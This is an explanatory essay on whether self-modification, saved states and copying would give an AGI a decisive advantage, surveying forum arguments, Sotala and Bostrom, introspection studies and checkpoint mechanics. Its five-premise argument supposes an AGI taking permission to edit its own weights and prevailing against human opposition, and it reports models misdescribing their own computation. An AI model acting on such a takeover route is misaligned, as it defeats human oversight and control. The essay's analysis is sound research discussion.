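# Would the ability to modify itself, save its state and swap cognitive modules give an AGI a decisive advantage over humans?

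## The claim, its origin and its premises

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. It would run as software, and anyone with access to a program can do things to it that they can't do to a living brain: read it, pause it, copy it, and change one part while leaving the rest alone. Many writers on the risks of AI have concluded that an AGI able to do all this to itself would far surpass humans, and some think it could take control of the world. Their critics answer that an AGI would be competing with companies, states and laboratories rather than lone human brains, and that these organizations also rely on computers and constantly change how they work.

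An AGI might be able to inspect its own computation, save its state and return to it later, rewrite its own software, change the hardware it runs on, and swap cognitive modules, which are parts of a mind that each do one kind of work and can be removed or replaced without rebuilding the rest. People can do very little of this with their own brains.

### An exchange about brains and software

The argument took a compact form around the turn of 2012 to 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Sebastian Benthall had argued there that large organisations, counted together with their computers, are already superhuman intelligences that improve themselves. Other members replied that organisations consist of people, and that human brains hold them back. Benthall did not see why this favoured the machine. As far as he could tell, an AGI could not directly change its hardware either,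 so the limits of brains as a computing platform gave it no immediate advantage of the "foom" kind. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast climb in an AI's abilities through its own efforts. Hanson and Yudkowsky, an economist and an AI theorist, debated the prospect at length in 2008.)

A commenter who wrote as novalis answered that the difficulty of changing the hardware was beside the point. What matters, on this view, is how little of human thinking is software that anyone can modify. The examples came mostly from a programmer's working life:

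- People cannot change the procedure by which their eyes and brain assemble an image. A proofreader might want to switch off the habit of silently correcting typos, and has no way to do it.
- People cannot "save the stack" when something interrupts them. A processor that receives an urgent signal stores a record of what it was in the middle of doing, deals with the signal, and resumes at exactly the same point. Someone who takes a phone call in the middle of a calculation has to piece it together again.
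- People cannot easily choose to think more slowly in exchange for holding more things in mind at once.
- People can monitor themselves only up to a point. A programmer who writes database commands by hand must neutralise certain characters in whatever a website's visitors type, or an attacker can smuggle in commands of their own. Every competent programmer knows the rule and will sooner or later forget it. Novalis pointed to the security holes in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. A program could modify itself so that it always followed the rule.
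- People cannot copy their skills. Two people who understand a body of code take about twice as long to train as one, and nobody can hand a colleague their present state of mind, so they spend a great deal of time explaining.

Novalis added that a computer could change all of these things, which would allow faster self-improvement. Novalis also said that an AI with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture, could alter its hardware, but considered this less important than the flexibility of software.

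Some of the examples are much stronger than others. Seeing typos better is a small convenience. The database example is weaker than it looks, because the programmer can use a software library that neutralises the dangerous characters every time, even if she forgets about them, without any change to her brain. Copying is the strongest example, because a person needs two or three decades of upbringing and schooling before doing much productive work, while a second copy of a trained program needs only the hardware to run it. Ordinary office tools give a human team nothing comparable.

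Benthall and novalis may also have disagreed less than it seems. Benthall denied that the advantage would be *immediate*, while novalis described things that would make self-improvement faster, and faster self-improvement could still take years to produce a lead.

### The standard lists of digital advantages

Most of novalis's items have counterparts in two longer inventories. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, surveyed what might favour a digital mind, meaning any mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI that people designed or an emulation of a human brain. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, had already used four categories, and the later paper has four as well:

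- *Hardware advantages*: faster sequential processing, more processing in parallel, and more memory.
- *Self-improvement advantages*: better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of work, and motivation that the mind can adjust, so that boredom and fatigue need not slow it down.
- *Co-operative advantages*: copying whole minds, perfect co-operation between copies that share one set of goals, clearer and faster communication, and the transfer of single skills.
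- *Human handicaps*: biases that come from limited computing power, from modelling every other mind as if it were human, and from holding beliefs because they are socially useful.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of signals between them, their number, storage capacity, and a group covering reliability, lifespan and sensors. The hardware gaps are very large. A neuron operates at no more than about 200 cycles a second, compared with some 2 billion for the microprocessors Bostrom had in mind, and human working memory holds four or five items. The other five advantages concern software: editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing,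 and new modules, senses and algorithms.

| Ability | Novalis's example | Sotala's inventory | Bostrom's inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting one's own computation | Limits of self-monitoring | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Saving and restoring a state | Saving the stack at an interruption | Rested "snapshots" of a mind; copying | Duplicability |
| Exchanging modules or skills | Copying a programmer's skill | Transfer of skills; new modules | Memory sharing; new modules |
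| Rewriting one's own software | Changing how vision works; trading speed for working memory | Better algorithms; adjustable motivation | Editability; new algorithms |
| Changing one's own hardware | The reconfigurable chip | More serial and parallel power | Expandable and reconfigurable hardware |

Neither inventory lists inspection separately. Sotala treats it as a condition of the rest, because a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes to its source code are sensible. Several of Bostrom's advantages need no self-modification. A digital mind without access to its own code would still run on fast processors, and its owners could still make ten thousand copies of it. These advantages make digital minds formidable in general, but they lend little support to the narrower claim that a mind's power over itself would be decisive.

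Sotala acknowledges that this narrower claim depends on how easy minds are to understand and alter. Faster hardware helps a digital mind only if hardware keeps progressing, and copying requires enough hardware to run the copies. Nearly everything else in the inventory, including new modules, the transfer of skills and the removal of biases, relies on minds being "sufficiently modifiable". Sotala reports two reasons to doubt that they are. Intelligent behaviour may arise from so many interacting elements that no one can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules for the parts. A mind could then improve itself only by systematically trying out related designs. General intelligence may also turn out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind them, which would make it slow to improve.

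### Weights, activations and context

When novalis wrote about modifiable software, it was natural to picture a program that people had written line by line, and that a clever enough program could therefore read. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, for which "software" means something different. Explaining the difference requires three terms.

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and a large network has billions of them. An automatic procedure called training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's outputs. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the system. A *checkpoint* is a stored copy of the weights, and anyone who has it can run the network or train it further.

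*Activations* are the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. The first layer takes the text as numbers and combines them with its weights, then each later layer works on the previous layer's result until the network produces its output. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

The *context* is the text and other input available to a language model as it works: its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and whatever the model has already written. The model produces its answer a small piece at a time, adding each piece to the context and then running again on the longer context.

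The weights correspond roughly to what a person has learned over a lifetime, the activations to what is going on in their head at the moment, and the context to the papers on their desk. One important difference is that a conversation leaves some trace in a person's brain, whereas an ordinary conversation with a language model doesn't change its weights. Information carries over to the next conversation only if another program stores text and puts it back into the context.

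The word "modifiable" covers operations that differ greatly in difficulty. Adding a line to the context is trivial. Overwriting weights is also easy, since any program with permission can write new numbers into a file. Knowing which numbers to write is hard, because no programmer gave them meanings. Sotala supposed that designers could deliberately build an AGI that was easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents. For a neural network, those documents would describe the network's shape and how its makers trained it, but not what each of the billions of weights contributes.

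### The argument in five premises

Neither novalis nor Benthall wrote the argument out in full. A complete version, drawing on the wider literature, runs as follows:

1. People cannot inspect most of their own thinking, save and restore a mental state, exchange one mental skill for another, or redesign their own brains.
2. An AGI running as software would have these abilities and could use them itself.
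3. Using them would raise its capability far above that of its rivals.
4. That lead would let it prevail against human opposition.
5. Its goals would conflict with human goals.

If all five premises are true, humanity loses to the AGI on something humans care about, perhaps their own survival. Novalis defended the claim about human limits and most of the claim about software, and partly supported the third premise with the remark about faster self-improvement. Novalis did not address human opposition or conflicting goals in the reply.

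The premise about software combines two claims that writers often conflate. The first is that these operations are possible on a digital mind, and the second is that the mind can carry them out itself. The first is true of present systems, since engineers at AI companies routinely save, copy and alter their models' weights. But that power belongs to whoever controls the files and the computers, and a model without write access to the server that stores its weights cannot change them. The second claim therefore requires showing that the system has permission to edit itself, or can take it, and that it has the computing power and understanding to do so usefully.

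The difficulty with the third premise is whether self-modification would benefit an AGI, rather than whether an AGI could do it. A mind that is free to change itself could still make itself worse, or find that each improvement takes more effort than the last. Sotala described how self-modification might go well. An AGI improves its ability to recognise patterns, notices inefficiencies in itself that it had missed, corrects them, and uses the processing time it saves to find more. This is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes the next easier to find. Such a sequence is possible, but whether real systems would follow it for long is an empirical question.

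The fifth premise, about goals, needs a separate argument because none of the five abilities gives a mind bad intentions. Sotala argued that human preferences are complex and poorly understood, and that perhaps only a narrow range of goals would, if a powerful mind achieved them, lead to results that people would welcome. A reader can reject this premise and still think that an AGI would have a decisive advantage, since only the first four premises bear on that question. The fifth is needed to conclude that the advantage would be dangerous.

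### Three meanings of "advantage"

Much of the argument's apparent force comes from a shift in the meaning of "advantage". The word can mean being better at a particular task. For example, a program that never forgets to neutralise dangerous characters in text is better than a person at that task, but perhaps at nothing else.

The advantage can also be in thinking in general. Sotala uses a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A mind with more of this ability than humans have would outperform them at most intellectual work, including kinds it had never done before.

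Finally, Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a later paper against Bostrom's argument, quotes the threshold as enough technological advantage "to achieve complete world domination".

The philosopher John Danaher examined Sotala's paper in a February 2013 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He named the claim that future AIs could have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans the "Decisive Advantage Thesis". The thesis mainly concerns thinking. Danaher introduces it through an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine,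 which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Danaher points out that the argument works only if the machine beats people on all the cognitive dimensions that machine design requires, and he calls that superiority a decisive advantage.

Danaher also uses the thesis in what he calls the doomsday argument. It holds that if something vastly more powerful than people has goals that undermine theirs, doom is likely to follow. A greater-than-human AI would probably be vastly more powerful and would probably have such goals, so doom is likely if one arrives. In this argument, "advantage" means power, but being better at designing computers does not make an AI able to defeat a state that wants to switch the computers off. Danaher recognises this gap and calls the links between Sotala's advantages and either argument "a little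 sketchy". He adds that showing AIs would have decisive advantages is not enough, because the advantages must be of a kind that could actually lead to an intelligence explosion or to doom.

Sotala defines *optimisation power* as an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on allies and resources as well as on mental faculties. An AGI might therefore lead in intelligence but trail badly in everything else. In one of Sotala's examples, a mind that runs 10 per cent faster than another gains more than an extra month of thinking every year, and so, Sotala argues, would outcompete any mind "with equal skills and resources". The calculation is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on that condition. Governments and large firms hold resources that a new AGI would not have on its first day, such as armies and power grids, and an extra month of thinking a year would not make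 up for lacking them.

### Who the rivals are

An advantage is always over somebody, and the argument looks very different depending on who that is.

Nearly all of novalis's examples compare an AGI with an unaided person, the weakest rival it could face. In that comparison the examples are hard to dispute, since a person cannot, for instance, restore yesterday's state of mind.

An organisation, the rival Benthall had in mind, is stronger because it combines many people with written records, procedures and ordinary computers. It can keep files, replace a department and rewrite its own software, whatever the limits of its employees' brains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense, but counts them as strong examples of collective intelligence. For the argument to hold against an organisation, an AGI must outperform a whole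 firm or ministry, which is much harder than outperforming the people in it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a still higher standard, defining an intelligence explosion as leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

An AGI's strongest rival is an organisation with its own AI. In 2012 such rivals were mostly hypothetical. Companies and governments now routinely use capable AI systems, and the company that trains such a system can copy it, restore it from a checkpoint or retrain it at will. If an AGI's advantage comes from being software, its opponents can use software with the same properties against it. The advantage would then have to come from something they lack, such as a better design, more computing power, an earlier start, or freedom from the safeguards they impose on their own systems. Having such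 opponents still does not make people safe. Sotala considered a world in which coalitions keep one another in check until some event breaks the balance. A sudden advance in one party's hardware or software could be such an event.

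## Access to one's own computation

Novalis complained that people can monitor themselves only up to a point, and implied that a program could do much better. "Access" to one's own computation can mean any of three abilities that a mind can have separately, and whether a program could do much better depends on which is meant.

A mind might have three kinds of access to its own computation. It might *report* its internal states, which is introspection if the process that produces the report depends on those states. It might *read* its own code or weights as data, as a program reads a file. Or it might *understand* what it has read well enough to know which changes would benefit it. A patient can look at a scan of her own brain and find nothing that would help her remember names, and a neuroscientist may know a great deal about memory that she never learned through introspection. People can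 report some of their mental states but cannot read their brains, while a program can in principle read every number it consists of. The argument for a machine advantage depends mostly on understanding, which Sotala made a condition of sensible self-modification.

### How well people explain their own behaviour

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

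In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide", an American brand. Across eight cues of this sort, the average frequency of the expected answers doubled, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

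People also believed they had been influenced by things that had not affected them. The researchers gave 152 students a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but left out a description of a baby's messy crib for some of them. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's reported emotional impact, yet 86 per cent of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect.

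Much of the argument depends on that last result, because if people describe their own mental processes just as outsiders would guess them to be, they are probably guessing too. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves using common-sense theories about what causes what. Because these theories are often correct, the explanations often are too, even though they are guesses.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which the researchers conceded. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said she liked the Tide box may have been naming a real cause, perhaps a more important one than the word pair. The researchers also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, so they could not rule out that people might be able to observe their own thinking if coached or interrupted in the middle of it.

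These effects showed up only across groups, which left open whether any particular person had given a false account. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could identify false accounts from individuals. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch at once in 13 per cent of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when suspicions voiced afterwards were included. They did no better with faces that looked very different. Their reasons for choices they had not made were as confident and detailed as their reasons for real ones. Some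 cited features that only the rejected face had. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so a trace of the real choice sometimes survived. The same researchers later switched samples of food and drink, and people detected no more than half of the switches, even between tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Psychologists have never agreed on how widely these findings apply. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treated Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with two other psychologists, Ericsson and Simon, as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the 1977 article's legacy mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme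 was continuing its work. It seems safe to conclude at least that people often misreport why they did something and can't tell from the inside when they are doing so.

### How a language model described its own addition

Language models make the same kind of mistake. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described methods for tracing a model's computation, reasoning that people can learn only so much about a model by talking to it. Its researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as "this number ends in 9". They then traced which features influenced which others as the model worked out an answer.

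Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, for the sum of 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel inside the network. One estimated the answer as "near 92". The other used only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. The researchers then tested the table in a list of scientific citations, where the model needed the same sum to predict a year. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

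When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found nothing like it when they traced the model's computation. Their explanation is that the model learned to do sums by whatever means worked in training, and separately learned to explain them by imitating the explanations that people write. Like the shoppers with the stockings, it gave the account that anyone would have expected.

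### Planting a concept and asking about it

A model trained on human writing can always produce a plausible description of its inner life, so conversation alone cannot show whether it introspects. To test this, the experimenter has to know the model's internal state before asking about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) met this requirement by inserting the state himself.

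Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, set four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate. The description must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. This influence must run inside the network, not through the model rereading its own earlier words, which an outside reader could also do. Finally, the model must register the state before putting it into words. A network could fail this last condition if an experimenter stimulated it so that it tended to produce the word "love", then asked what it was thinking about. It might answer "I am thinking about love" only because that word had become likely, without first registering the state.

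Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about {word}", then subtracted its average activations for many other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the word's concept. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added those numbers to its activations while it answered, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word, so that it could not have inferred the answer from its own text, and then named the concept correctly.

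Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Without an injection, the commercially released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. In a control experiment, the same injections did not increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions, which ruled out the possibility that they simply pushed it towards saying yes.

The 20 per cent figure is for the best layer and a well-chosen injection strength, which Lindsey found by trying many. At low strengths the model usually noticed nothing. At high strengths the concept dominated its answers, and at still higher strengths the text became garbled. In one trial with "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Success also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials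 suggested introspection. He calls the ability highly unreliable, notes that an injection is unlike anything that happens to a model in ordinary use, and says that he did not directly demonstrate his fourth condition.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found similar abilities in models from other developers, in the Qwen and Llama families, and showed that noticing an injection is easier than identifying it. The models detected injections at substantial rates, with no false alarms in 30 control trials for one and 50 for the other. But they often named the wrong concept, and frequently guessed "apple". Lindsey had also found that "apple" was one of the two most common words in the false alarms of an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.

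How often a model reports an injection also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default the model denied the injection nearly every time, but the researchers found a clear signal of detection when they decoded the activations in its middle layers. The signal faded in the last layers before the output. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common, so the model was still far from identifying the concepts reliably. A low detection rate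 may therefore reflect how developers trained a model to talk about itself as much as what the network registers.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

None of these experiments tests whether a model can report on itself better than an outsider can, which is what Nisbett and Wilson tested in their readers with the missing crib passage. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *Looking Inward* (2024) claims that some language models have it and can learn facts about themselves that their training data neither contain nor imply. It compares this to a student in class who knows she is thinking about her sick grandmother, though nobody watching her does. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) treats such access as a requirement for introspection.

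Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 openly available models on grammar and word prediction. A model's knowledge of grammar can be measured directly from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Song compared each model's answers to questions such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" with its own probabilities and with those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. The answers were often correct, but Song found no evidence that they matched the model's own probabilities better than the other model's.

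The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest. An injected concept is a strong, out-of-place signal in the model's current activations. Knowledge of grammar is stored in the weights, and a model can use it constantly without representing that it has it. A network may therefore be able to notice a foreign signal even if it cannot survey what it knows. Surveying its own knowledge would be more useful for self-modification, but the evidence for that kind of introspection is the weakest.

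### What reaches the point of being sayable

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published an account of why models can report some things about themselves and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* borrows its framework from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's work happens unnoticed in specialised systems, and only a small selection enters a shared "workspace" that the other systems can use.

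The researchers looked for activations that the model could readily turn into words. For each layer of the network, they measured how a small change in its activations would alter those in the final layer, from which the model picks its next word. They averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts to get J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)], where *h* stands for the activations and *E* for the average. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then applying the network's usual last step, gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model say, either immediately or later on. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, because a table of derivatives like J is called a Jacobian, and the part of the activations it picks out the J-space.

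They then split the representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and everything else. The part inside accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and swapped it for another in the model's activations before it answered. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped only the part inside the J-space, and in 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest at equal strength.

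Some of this difference follows from the method, since the lens selects patterns by their tendency to produce words. An experiment with Spanish text is more informative. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, describes how the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The part of the network that produced the Spanish used information that the model's report did not draw on.

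The sayable part is small but important. When the researchers deleted it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. The lens can also show such steps as they happen. When the team told the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the J-space and then, in later layers, "seven". These intermediate results become available, but how the network squared the 3 stays hidden, like the table of last digits in the addition example. Nisbett and Wilson quoted the psychologist George Miller making a similar point about people, who are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the process that produces them.

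Current models report on their own states much as humans do. They have partial and unreliable access to some states and confidently misdescribe others. Models newer than those in these experiments may report more, since the two most capable models Lindsey tested did best. But the evidence so far does not suggest that running as software gives a mind a clear view of itself.

### A model with its own weights on file

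Software can have a means of reading its own computation that brains lack, but it doesn't get this automatically. In an early LessWrong discussion, one commenter called it a myth that an AGI would come already connected to databases and have its thoughts recorded in a form that other programs could use. The commenter argued that a word processor doesn't play video games well merely because both run on a computer, and that Fritz, a chess program, doesn't gain access to the machine's other resources by being in its memory. Another commenter agreed that the connection is not automatic but argued that it comes in degrees. A pocket calculator and a postal service that returns answers in six weeks both give access to arithmetic, but the calculator makes its user more productive because it is faster.

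Both points have held up. Developers now routinely connect language models to databases and search engines, so that half of the objection is much weaker. The half about a system's own internals still applies, because a language model receives only its context. Its weights are in the memory of the computer it runs on, but it cannot access them unless somebody provides a tool.

Suppose an AGI built as a neural network receives a complete file of its own weights. If it had 100 billion weights and a context that held a million pieces of text, it could look at no more than one hundred-thousandth of the file at a time, even if each weight took up only one piece. Reading the weights would not help much anyway, because they are unlabeled numbers and the same weights take part in many different jobs. Somebody would have to run the network to see what it does with a given input.

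So the AGI would have to study itself by experiment. It would run a copy on thousands of inputs, record the activations, look for patterns that correspond to something meaningful, then alter those patterns and check whether the copy's behaviour changed as predicted. Human interpretability researchers already study models this way, and an AGI studying its own weights would be doing the same work. Its introspective reports might hint at where to look, but the experiments described above suggest it would have to check every one.

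Software does a growing share of this work, an approach researchers call automated interpretability. In Lindsey's experiments, another language model graded the answers. Computing the Jacobian lens requires the model's weights, a thousand texts and enough computing power, but no human judgment. Anthropic has published code for it and a demonstration on models whose weights anyone can download. A capable AI system with a copy of its own weights and permission to run programs could therefore apply the lens to itself today.

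These methods would give an AGI useful but very incomplete information about its own computation. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The methods behind the addition example reveal more of the mechanism, but Anthropic acknowledges that they too capture only part of the computation. They are poor at explaining why a feature did not become active, and they miss much of how the network moves information from one place in a text to another. Their predictions are also sometimes wrong. For example, features for unfamiliar names seemed to make the model decline to answer questions about people it did not know, but turning those features on in a question about the basketball player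 Michael Jordan did not make it decline.

Introspection has proved hard to explain even with full access to the network. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected 500 concepts, of which 242 had a detection rate of at least 32 per cent. The researchers had chosen every injected pattern and could inspect every weight, but a statistical model that used the patterns to predict which concepts would be easy to detect explained only 44.4 per cent of the variation between concepts.

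Partial understanding can still be enough for a useful change. The July 2026 research implied that a model's silent reasoning uses representations of things it might later say. If so, training what a model says when it is interrupted and asked to reflect should also affect what it does when uninterrupted. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles at such interruptions, and its behaviour improved in uninterrupted situations that the training had not covered. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. The researchers understood enough about the network to predict that this unusual kind of training would work, but they relied on the ordinary training process to find the weight changes, which it could have done even if they had understood much less. The gain was also in conduct rather than ability.

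An AGI with access to its own computation would have advantages over a person trying to understand her own brain. It could record every activation exactly, repeat an experiment as often as it liked, and delete part of a copy to find out what that part did, none of which neuroscientists can do with a living human brain. But engineers with access to the AGI's files could run the same experiments without any introspection.

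## Saving, restoring and copying a mind's state

Repeating an experiment on a mind exactly requires returning the mind to its earlier state. Novalis had a more modest use for this ability, which was resuming a task after an interruption. A processor that "saves the stack" can do this without losing its place, but a person often can't. Restoring a saved state would also let a mind undo mistakes, replay its past and try many approaches from one starting point.

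### What an interruption costs a person

Much of what a person is thinking at any moment exists only in working memory, which keeps a small amount of information ready for immediate use. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviews the evidence on its size and puts the limit at about four chunks on average. A chunk is whatever a person treats as a single unit, so someone who knows of the FBI can remember the letters F, B and I as one chunk instead of three. The estimate applies when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into bigger chunks. In ordinary work they do both, so they can handle more than four items.

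Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. They gave 300 students a repeating seven-step task, with the order of the steps given by the letters of UNRAVEL. At U, for example, students judged whether a character was underlined or in italics. Every six steps or so, they had to type a few characters before continuing. After interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds, students went to the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent otherwise. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step, still raised the rate from 2.0 to 4.3 per cent.

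The interruptions sometimes made the students lose their place, though the great majority of the time they kept it. The effect was brief, since the error rate returned to normal after one step. The students could all spell the word, so they still knew the order, and the interruptions didn't make them worse at the judgments themselves.

Interruptions also slow people down. In another experiment, Altmann and Trafton found that people took 3.8 seconds to resume a complex task, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis found in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008) that the delay grows when the interruption is longer or more demanding.

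Losing a few seconds after an interruption hardly matters in most jobs, but programmers seem to lose much more. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers, counting a new session whenever someone returned after a break of at least 15 minutes. Programmers changed code within the first minute in only 10 per cent of the sessions that included editing. In about 30 per cent, they made their first change after more than half an hour. Some of that delay was surely ordinary work, and the researchers suspected that programmers spent many of the longest delays hunting for bugs. The researchers also couldn't tell why people had stopped.

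### What notes and habits recover

Simple reminders can make up for much of what people forget. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag certain circles to a different side. They typically get 50 to 60 per cent of these special cases right from memory, and 90 to 100 per cent if they can set a reminder by moving a circle close to its destination in advance. People tend to overuse reminders, setting them even when relying on memory would earn more points.

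*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) reports a survey of 371 programmers, which found that they rely heavily on notes to resume work. Unintentional cues can help too. Parnin and Rugaber cite an experiment in which people resumed faster if the mouse pointer was still on the last button they had clicked. They also cite evidence that written notes help people recall a task but leave them with a poorer memory of its details than mental notes do.

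Practice is a less reliable remedy. Altmann and Hambrick had 224 people perform a procedural task in two sessions on separate days, and found that practice increased their errors after interruptions. Altmann told Medical Xpress (2017) that a skilled nurse who gives medication faster may remember less accurately which step she has just done, although he thought experts had probably worked out ways to keep their place.

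The main advantage of saving a mind's state over writing notes is that a copy of a computer's memory includes everything in it, whether or not anyone noticed that it mattered. Notes preserve only what their writer thought to put down, so a programmer's hunch that a bug is somewhere in the date-handling code may never be recorded. The advantage is largest for work that depends on a lot of half-finished reasoning.

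### What a computer must store

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To stop a model between two tokens and later continue as if nothing had happened, its operator needs five things:

1. *The weights.* One checkpoint serves every conversation. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download, has about 70 billion weights and takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight.
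2. *The context.* This is mostly text and takes very little space. A hundred thousand tokens of English fill roughly 0.4 megabytes.
3. *The key-value cache.* In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to look back at that token later. The cache stores these lists so that the model need not compute them again.
4. *The random state.* The network gives a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random. The program's draws follow from a starting number called the seed, so the operator must store the seed and how far the sequence has run.
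5. *The state of its tools and files.* A model that writes programs or searches the web changes things outside itself, and it will expect to find them as it left them.

For a model of the standard design, the size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The first 2 in the formula is there because each token has both a key and a value. A head is one of several lookups that a layer performs in parallel, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Many newer models need less memory than the formula gives because they compress the keys and values or limit some layers to recent tokens.

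The cache is about 80,000 times larger than the text it represents, but the weights and the text fully determine its contents. The operator can delete it, keep the text, and rebuild the cache later by running the text through the network again. That takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or some 14 quadrillion operations for 100,000 tokens. Storing the cache instead makes resuming faster.

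An exact replay requires the same hardware and software settings as well as the same data, which makes it harder to achieve than the list suggests. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If a server processes the same request alongside different ones, it may compute slightly different probabilities and occasionally draw a different token, after which the rest of the answer can change completely.

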